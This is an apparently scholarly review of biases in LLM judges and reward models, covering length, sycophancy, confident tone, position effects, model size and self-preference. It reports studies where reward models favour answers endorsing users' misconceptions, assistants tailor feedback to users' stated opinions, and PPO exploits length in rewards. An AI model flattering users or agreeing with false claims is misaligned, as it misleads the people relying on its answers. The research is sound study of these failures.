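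Raters in WebGPT chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model exaggerated this preference. Its scores followed length closely, and PPO more than doubled the length of the average answer. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model was nearly undecided on most comparisons, and that its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when that was wrong.

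They then balanced the data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, and the model trained with the new reward wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF (148 tokens on average, down from 203), so RLHF doesn't have to make a model wordier. Its answers also beat the standard PPO model's in 57% of comparisons.

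In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting models beat the instruction-tuned model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with the learned reward. Language models from OpenAI judged these comparisons, so a length bias in the judges could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the instruction-tuned model on WebGPT, those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer than the answers from the model trained with the length formula, which won 56%.

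More recent reward models and judges still favour length to some degree. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them wordier while changing as little else as possible. They tested four open reward models and three commercial LLM judges, and report that the models preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time. The LLM judges disagreed with people most about length and vagueness.

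This is better evidence about grading than longer outputs are, but it comes from finished models. Neither study compared the same language model's grading before and after RLHF. There is therefore good evidence that a biased reward model makes a language model write wordier answers, but it is still an inference that this training also makes the model a biased judge.

### Agreement in preference data and reward models

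Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user, even when the user is wrong. To investigate its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic researchers, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, then used these labels in a statistical model to predict which answer human raters had preferred.

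Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, because no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model label both the validity of users' claims and how far each answer supported those claims. In a check on 299 examples, the model's decisions about whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time.

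In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets.

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. For moral and interpersonal claims labelled invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement in human feedback evidently varies.

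Shapira and colleagues suggest why some datasets might contain more of it. People may favour answers that match their own beliefs, and a rater who also wrote the prompt is more likely to share its mistake. The large gap in Chatbot Arena would fit this explanation, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models learn from such data. For each of many factual questions, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's wrong belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the correcting answers a higher average score on most prompts, but favoured the endorsing answers on roughly 30% to 40%.

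The researchers then took an instruction-tuned model, sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As their formula predicts, sampling more answers made the output more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned one.

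Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model, a reward model trained on human and AI judgements, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that supported the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so part of that result may reflect detail rather than agreement. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

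The sycophantic answers were also unusually convincing because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers usually preferred the explained correction too, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

### Agreement after tuning, and the effect of size

Early work linked sycophancy to both RLHF and model size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) described a user with certain views to the model, then asked for its opinion on a related question. According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), they found that sycophancy increased with model size up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes increased it.

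Wei and colleagues repeated the test on Google's PaLM models and on Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it at every size, by 26.0% in the smallest model. None of these models were trained with RLHF, so sycophancy can arise without it. The researchers suggest that the tuning data may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions.

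A less troubling possible explanation for the effect of size is that larger models are better at working out which option the described user would choose. Similarly, a judge can be swayed by a claim about the majority only if it understands the claim.

But lack of knowledge doesn't explain the whole effect. Wei and colleagues also asked Flan-PaLM about absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest model rejected them nearly every time. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of every size tended to agree too.

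Size is not the only influence on sycophancy, and stronger models are not always more sycophantic. In preliminary tests, Wei and colleagues saw no significant sycophancy in ChatGPT or Bard, and Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the hardest of five assistants to sway with a suggested answer. These assistants come from different families, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of size.

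Before-and-after measurements of RLHF show mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy: adopting a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating such mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed.

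*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compares these stages in three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using three tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often the model sides with the user, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and similar behaviour when users ask for personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

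| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
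| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine cases (by 4.2 points on average), lowered it in four (by 3.6 on average), and left one unchanged. The differences between the base and instruction-tuned models were mostly much larger, but they also went in both directions. The instruction-tuned models gave up correct answers less often, and they sided with users' opinions and validated their feelings more often. But most of SmolLM3's increase on the opinion test came from mid-training, an extra stage before instruction tuning that used a smaller, higher-quality set of data. Its SycEval score was only 24.5 after mid-training, and instruction tuning then raised it to 53.4. The base models' scores are less reliable because those models produced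 more malformed answers.

The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came only after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training example activated it. Preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones in all three families, which fits the findings from human comparisons. But the instruction data activated it about as strongly on average, and the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

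The conclusion is reasonable for these three models, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Language models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so human preferences may have entered at that stage. The preference data is also not purely human, since GPT-4.1 chose the winning answers for part of OLMo 3's data. All three developers used DPO or a closely related method, whereas Shapira and colleagues saw an increase with PPO, which trains against a separate reward model and might behave differently.

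### Sycophancy in grading

A sycophantic judge could favour an answer because it flatters the person who asked the question, or adjust its verdict to please the person who requested the grading. Different experiments are relevant to these two problems.

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied flattery in answers. They wrote questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and had GPT-4o write a flattering and a more neutral version of each answer. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time. The three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

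The reward models in the same study chose flattering answers about as often as people did, so RLHF may not explain this difference. The LLM judges can't simply have copied an average human preference, because their preference was much stronger. Their developers may have used different raters, or training may have amplified a small preference, as it did with length. Finding out would require testing earlier versions of these judges.

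Sharma and colleagues tested whether assistants adjust their feedback to match the opinion of the person requesting it. They asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then repeated the request for the same texts with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". All five gave more positive feedback when the user said they liked the text and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it.

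The researchers also measured this bias on the arguments during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, and it increased. Of the experiments on length, agreement and confidence discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that RLHF adds a grading bias, because it tracks one model's evaluations of fixed texts during training. However, it covers only one model, which wrote free-form comments rather than giving scores or choosing between two answers. The preference model had also learned partly from AI judgements, so human raters may not be the only source of the increase.

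A judge can also pass bias on to the model it helps to train. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading criteria that emphasised these values, and trained comparison models with criteria that suppressed them.

After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions. The increase is small, and the researchers had searched for values that would cause it, but it shows that the wording of a judge's instructions can introduce sycophancy without any human comparisons.

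### Confident tone

Third, judges may learn to favour confident answers because raters trust such answers. Zhou and colleagues call this preference assertiveness bias. In their example, the wrong answer about 0.9 and 0.11 begins with "Undoubtedly" instead of citing an invented reference work.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it answers correctly on about 80% of the questions to which it gives 80% confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that its calibration was worse after post-training. Post-training included more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

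In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) examined reward models more directly and found that these models tended to give higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, whatever their quality. Under the formulas above, such a reward would make a tuned model more likely to write confident answers, including when it is wrong.

Jargon may work similarly, since it can give an impression of expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers in a sample of preference data contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time, and the models favoured jargon much more often than people did. As with length, a weak tendency in the training data accompanied a strong one in the reward models.

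Miscalibration and assertiveness bias are separate problems in a judge. A judge may claim to be 95% sure of verdicts that are right only 70% of the time and still treat hesitant and confident answers equally, while a judge that is well calibrated on exam questions may be misled by the word "undoubtedly". The drop in GPT-4's calibration is therefore little help in predicting which answers GPT-4 would choose as a judge. The evidence from reward models is more relevant, but like the evidence on length, it consists of the reward models' scores, not verdicts from the language models trained with them.

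### Tests on successive checkpoints

In tests that did not involve grading, some other biases were weaker after RLHF and others were stronger. Tjuatja and colleagues credited RLHF with making Llama-2's chat versions less sensitive to the order of survey options. But text-davinci-003 showed a stronger certainty effect than text-davinci-002.

OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 allow a more direct test, because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Yang and colleagues used these checkpoints to study how the models answer users. Researchers could instead have them grade a fixed set of answer pairs, then swap the order of the answers, pad one without adding content, make one more flattering or more confident, and add a sentence about which answer the user prefers. If one of these changes affected the DPO checkpoint's grades more than the instruction-tuned checkpoint's, that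 would be evidence that preference tuning had changed the judge.

Such a test would need the same safeguards as other comparisons between training stages. It would include only pairs on which every checkpoint gives a usable verdict, repeat the DPO stage with several random seeds, and use an instruction-tuned checkpoint that is already a competent judge.

With DPO models, researchers can also test whether a learned preference for length affects grading. They can calculate the implicit reward for each of two answers from the probabilities that the models before and after DPO assign to it, then ask the tuned model which answer is better. If the implicit reward rises with length but the tuned model's verdicts do not favor longer answers, the preference has affected the model's writing but not its grading. If the implicit reward rises with length and the tuned model's verdicts favor longer answers,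 while those of the instruction-tuned checkpoint do not, DPO has probably passed the bias on to the judge.

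## Model size and sensitivity to order, length, style and context

CoBBLEr grouped judges by size, but the groups mixed model families and tuning methods, so they could not show whether larger judges are less biased. Newer studies cover more models, including several families at more than one size. They mostly find that larger judges are more accurate, but the effect of size on bias depends on which bias is measured and how much the two answers differ in quality.

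### How JudgeBiasBench adds a cue

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For each of twelve biases, they changed 500 pairs so that an irrelevant cue worked against the better answer.

Seven of the biases concern an answer's wording or appearance: its length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, cheerfulness, and specific details such as numbers. For each, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to remove it, changing as little else as possible.

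Testing the other five biases required no rewriting. For bandwagon bias, the researchers stated in the prompt that most people prefer the worse answer. For "superficial reflection", they put the better answer first and inserted "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" before the worse one, so that it looked like a considered correction. For position bias, they moved the worse answer from second place to first. For gender and race, they added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better answer and checked whether the judge stopped preferring it.

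Rewriting can accidentally improve an answer. In one of the similar pairs made for training, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and rewriting a reply with attractive formatting turned it into a useful guide to debating that was better than the original favourite. To catch such cases in the benchmark, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and the gender and race pairs again, and dropped those on which it no longer agreed with the human ranking. This left 291 to 397 pairs for each of these nine biases. Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the human ranking still held in 97.

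This filter may make strong judges look more resistant than they are. It removes any pair on which the cue fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those pairs are probably the most likely to fool other strong judges too.

The score is the bias sensitivity defined earlier. It leaves out verdicts that were already wrong, because a cue that favours the worse answer can't win over a judge that already prefers it. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, judged 3,235 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly, and the cues overturned 886 of those verdicts:

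886 ÷ 3,235 ≈ 27%

### Larger and smaller judges in JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven judges that write a verdict and seven reward models that output a score. Four of the eleven had special training for grading. These are the results for the other seven, as percentages:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Position | All twelve biases | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
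| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 | 83.4 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 83.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 25.4 | 12.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 45.8 | 22.2 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 69.1 |

The two small Qwen models lost about twice as many correct verdicts as the top four judges. But GPT-3.5-Turbo was easier to sway than either, and CoBBLEr listed ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, at 175 billion parameters. Two or three years of progress in training evidently mattered more than a large advantage in size.

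The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts on the nine biases that apply to reward models, while Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, lost about 21%. A model with 8 billion parameters can therefore be about as resistant as a much larger one, at least to these biases.

The advantage of the larger judges also depends on the bias. Formatting misled Claude 3.7 Sonnet as often as it misled Qwen3-8B. Kimi K2 was among the judges most resistant to length, but it lost a quarter of its correct verdicts when the answers swapped places. In the bandwagon test described earlier, a false majority swayed Kimi K2 about as often as it swayed Qwen3-8B.

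The position test can detect only a preference for the first slot, because the original pairs always put the better answer first. A judge that favoured the last slot would get many of these pairs wrong, and the test would exclude those verdicts.

The same arrangement affects the reflection test, where the better answer was always in the first slot. The phrase "Wait, wait, wait" overturned only 7.1% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts, the lowest figure for any judge. But Qwen3-8B strongly favours the first slot, and this preference may have hidden the phrase's effect.

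### One family at several sizes

Zhou and colleagues studied size more directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They turned each model into two judges, one that writes a verdict and one that outputs a score. Accuracy rose with size for both kinds of judge, with and without cues. Bias sensitivity fell noticeably with size in the judges that write a verdict, but stayed low and roughly flat in those that output a score.

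The researchers had first trained all these judges to resist the twelve biases. At 7 billion parameters, that training cut the sensitivity of the judge that writes a verdict from 26.9% to 10.8%, and the version that outputs a score ended at 12.2%. The experiment therefore measures how well models of different sizes learn to resist these cues. It can't show whether, without that training, a 14-billion-parameter judge is less biased than a 0.5-billion one.

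Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger judges of the first kind rely less on superficial features, and that training on differences between scores keeps the second kind stable. If the smallest models often guess, that could also explain part of the contrast, because guessing makes a judge look sensitive to any cue. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, which removes one source of random changes.

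### Decision biases in 45 models

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison across model sizes, but it tests decisions rather than grading. It covers 45 models and eight biases. In a typical problem, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as framing bias, since 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

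Working with psychologists, the researchers wrote 220 scenarios and filled in the details of each in 25 ways. They presented every version at five levels of detail, which made 27,500 prompts. Some models answered the prompts at several temperatures, and the total across all models was about 2.9 million responses.

The paper's abstract states that a size above 32 billion parameters "can reduce bias in 39.5% of cases". Elsewhere the paper describes the same number as a reduction of "up to 39.5%", and it never shows the calculation. The number exactly matches the gap between the most and least biased models. On average across the eight biases, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the biased answer 57.3% of the time and o4-mini did so 17.8% of the time:

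57.3 − 17.8 = 39.5 percentage points

If that is its origin, the figure compares a tiny Alibaba model with an OpenAI reasoning model of undisclosed size. It would then be neither a share of cases nor a measure of the effect of passing 32 billion parameters.

The Qwen2.5 family gives a better idea of what size does. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the bias:

| Bias | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
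|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | 35.5 | 31.8 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Anchoring | 43.7 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 23.9 |
| Framing | 70.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Representativeness | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Average of all eight | 57.3 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind) almost disappeared as the models grew, but representativeness bias (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) did not decrease. Average bias in this model family fell with size up to 32 billion parameters and did not fall further in the larger models.

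Across all 45 models, size explained less than 1% of the variation in representativeness bias, about 2% in anchoring, 12% in framing and 20% in interpretation bias, the tendency to read a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event. Other families improved less steadily than Qwen2.5. Gemma 2 gave the biased answer 43.2% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 42.8% at 9 billion and 29.0% at 27 billion.

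The test itself may be one reason for the lack of progress on representativeness. In Knipper and colleagues' example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and the other a shirt and dress pants, and naming the one in dress pants as the therapist counts as biased. But clothes are evidence of a person's job, so a better reasoner has no obvious reason to stop using them.

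The scores also lack a comparison without the cue, unlike Itzhak and colleagues' bias score. A small model that misunderstands the question will often pick the biased option by accident, so part of the improvement up to 32 billion parameters could come from better comprehension rather than from less bias. The study can't separate the two.

### Two conflicting reports on length

Two studies disagree about length bias in current judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found almost no length bias in any of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges and found that three clearly preferred longer answers. All five are among the 21, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

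| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Preference for formatting (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

Norman and colleagues used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from real models and verdicts from human experts. For each judge, they calculated the correlation between the difference in length between the two answers and the judge's verdict. The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini.

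Soumik created pairs that should end in a tie. For 50 questions, a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the shorter one 16% of the time and a tie otherwise would score 0.44. The style test works the same way, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text.

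The two length measures have different scales and use different kinds of pairs. In most MT-Bench pairs, one answer is probably better, and a judge that can identify it has little need to rely on length. Suppose a judge has a preference of 0.4 for longer answers on the 10% of pairs that are nearly tied, and no length preference on the rest. Its overall preference would be 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The correlation would also be about 0.04 if we counted only which answer was longer, not by how much.

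That is still four times the highest value that Norman and colleagues report. Their correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. Even a fair judge should probably show a somewhat positive correlation, because longer answers are often more complete.

The correlations might be near zero because of how they were calculated. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. If they reversed the verdict for the second order without also reversing the length difference, any preference for length would mostly cancel out. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this. Either way, the correlations are weak evidence that length bias has gone, especially because a length cue overturned between 11% and 41% of correct verdicts for the 2025 judges in JudgeBiasBench.

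Soumik's test has weaknesses too. With 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, and some readers might reasonably find them more helpful, so a preference for them may not be entirely a bias. Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so those that showed no preference for padding weren't just indifferent to length.

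The evidence on formatting is a little stronger because it includes a human comparison. On 30 pairs, two annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53%. There were only two annotators, but most of the judges chose markdown much more often than they did.

### Why the position results differ

The studies' results on position bias also conflict. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges and called it negligible. Norman and colleagues measured a position score of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the highest in their study.

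Soumik's position test gives the judge two identical answers and allows it to declare a tie. The judge only has to detect that the texts match, which is much easier than comparing two different answers.

Another of Soumik's experiments suggests that position still matters. It uses LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of pairs when judging them in a single order, but on 62.3% when it had to give the same verdict in both orders. It must have chosen correctly in one order but not the other on about 11% of pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same test.

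### Size, generation and developer

Norman and colleagues' list contains several pairs of models from the same developer and generation. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, but the cheaper model in each pair is presumably smaller. The position score is the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the first answer. The last two columns give the percentage of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, for pairs in which the researchers measured this for both models.

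| Larger and smaller model | Position score, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.004, 0.015 | 3.8%, 4.1% | 2.2%, 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.083, 0.013 | 11.4%, 13.7% | 10.5%, 19.6% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.053, 0.050 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | 0.045, 0.047 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash | 0.002, 0.125 | – | – |

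Larger models did not consistently get better position scores. The larger model scored much better in the Gemini pair, much worse in the GPT-5.4 pair, and about the same as the smaller one in the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o pairs. The Gemini difference may not be due to size alone. The researchers turned off written reasoning where they could to keep the judges comparable, but they allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 128 tokens and Flash none.

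The percentage of changed verdicts is easier to interpret than the position score. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's verdicts, so the first answer can have won at most 59.5% of the time across both orders. That would limit the position score to 0.095, but Qwen 3 8B's is 0.192. One possible reason is that a tie counts as a verdict that the first answer didn't win, which would make a judge that often declares ties look biased.

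In both model pairs with data, the larger model changed its verdict less often. The difference was small on MT-Bench and large on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder and one answer is objectively correct.

A model's generation can matter as much as its size. From Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, the share of changed verdicts fell from 7.4% to 4.1% on MT-Bench and from 14.6% to 8.5% on JudgeBench. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the share rose from 7.8% to 11.4% on MT-Bench but fell from 18.1% to 10.5% on JudgeBench.

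Differences between developers can also outweigh size. DeepSeek V3.2 is several times larger than Llama 3.3 70B, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdicts slightly more often on MT-Bench (8.8% against 7.7%). For style and length, only Soumik compares two models from one family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Pro, the larger model, had slightly higher scores for both, but the samples are too small to show a real difference. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which Soumik places in the same top tier as Gemini 2.5 Pro, differed far more from each other on formatting than the two Gemini models did.

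### The gap in quality between the answers

Size could reduce measured bias without changing how much a judge likes an irrelevant cue. A larger judge is usually better at telling which answer is better, which leaves the cue fewer close decisions to tip. A simple invented model shows how this would work:

P(better answer wins) = σ(a × d − c)

Here d is the difference in quality between the answers, a is the judge's ability to detect it, c is how strongly a cue biases the judge towards the worse answer, and σ converts the result into a probability, as it did for reward models. Suppose c = 1 for two judges. The cue lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 73% to 50% for a weak judge with a × d = 1, but only from 95% to 88% for a strong judge with a × d = 3. If the cue never turned a wrong verdict into a right one, their bias sensitivities would be about 32% and 8%.

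When the answers are equally good, d is 0 and the judge's ability drops out of the formula. The cue then lowers the chance that the answer it doesn't favor wins from 50% to 27%. Under this formula, a larger judge should resist the cue better than a smaller one only when one answer is better than the other.

Comparing MT-Bench with JudgeBench offers a rough check. A judge that can solve a JudgeBench problem can easily identify the wrong answer, but one that can't solve it may be unable to tell which answer is better. If the account is right, weak judges should be much less consistent on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the strongest judges should not be.

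Judges that were less accurate on JudgeBench tended to change more of their verdicts there. Llama 3.3 70B's share of changed verdicts rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Both were right on only about two thirds of the JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on about 96%, and they changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Across the 17 judges with both figures, accuracy on JudgeBench and the share of changed verdicts have a correlation of about −0.9. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a judge that gives contradictory verdicts on a pair must be wrong at least once.

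Soumik tested two Gemini models. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is better, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83.5% of pairs and Flash on 80.0%. On pairs that should have been ties, Pro's biases toward length and formatting were no weaker than Flash's. This is the pattern the account predicts, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

JudgeBiasBench can't test the second half of the prediction, because one answer in every pair is supposed to be better. Its larger Qwen2.5 judges were less sensitive, which could mean that they give less weight to irrelevant cues or only that they detect the difference in quality more reliably. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test one model family at several sizes on both tied and unequal pairs.

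The distinction matters most when judges compare the best models, whose answers are often close in quality. A judge that rarely makes mistakes on unequal pairs could still choose based on formatting in many of these comparisons. Soumik therefore recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging, which removes the cue for judges of any size.

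## Why post-training can make a judge favour its own answers

Researchers can test a judge for length bias by padding an answer and for position bias by changing its position. Self-preference is harder to test because the cue is who wrote the answer, which an ordinary grading prompt doesn't include. If a judge favours its own answers, either something in their text sets them apart or something else in the prompt identifies them as the judge's own.

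Four explanations are common, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What sways the judge | Prediction | Possible in a base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Signs that the judge wrote the text | No self-preference where the judge can't pick out its own text | Probably not |
| Familiarity | How predictable the text is | Equal favour for equally predictable text by others | Yes |
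| Shared training data | Habits learned from the same examples | Favour for other models trained on similar answers | Only if the shared text was in pretraining |
| Assigned identity | A name or label | Favour follows the label, even a false one | Untested |

Judges may favour their own answers less than early studies suggested. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments from four well-known papers and attributes an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured to the judges' uncertainty. An explanation that fits the raw scores could therefore mostly be fitting noise.

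### Recognising its own text

In this research, self-recognition means only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, which doesn't imply awareness. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B-chat summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked which summary the model had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

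The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%. The models' preference for their own summaries also rose, and across all the fine-tuned versions it increased roughly linearly with accuracy.

This could happen without recognition causing the preference, for example if fine-tuning made the models write better summaries, which would be easier to identify and deserve higher grades. To check this, the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning, and the judges slightly preferred the old ones. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels. Those models fell on the same line, which suggests that the relationship isn't specific to training on recognition.

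Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in general, and it is harder to exclude the possibility that this raised both scores. Both are based on the probability that a model gives to its own summary, so greater confidence would raise both if the model already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions. The two prompts also show the same kind of pair and ask for the same kind of answer, so training a model to choose its own summary on one question may make it more likely to do so on the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

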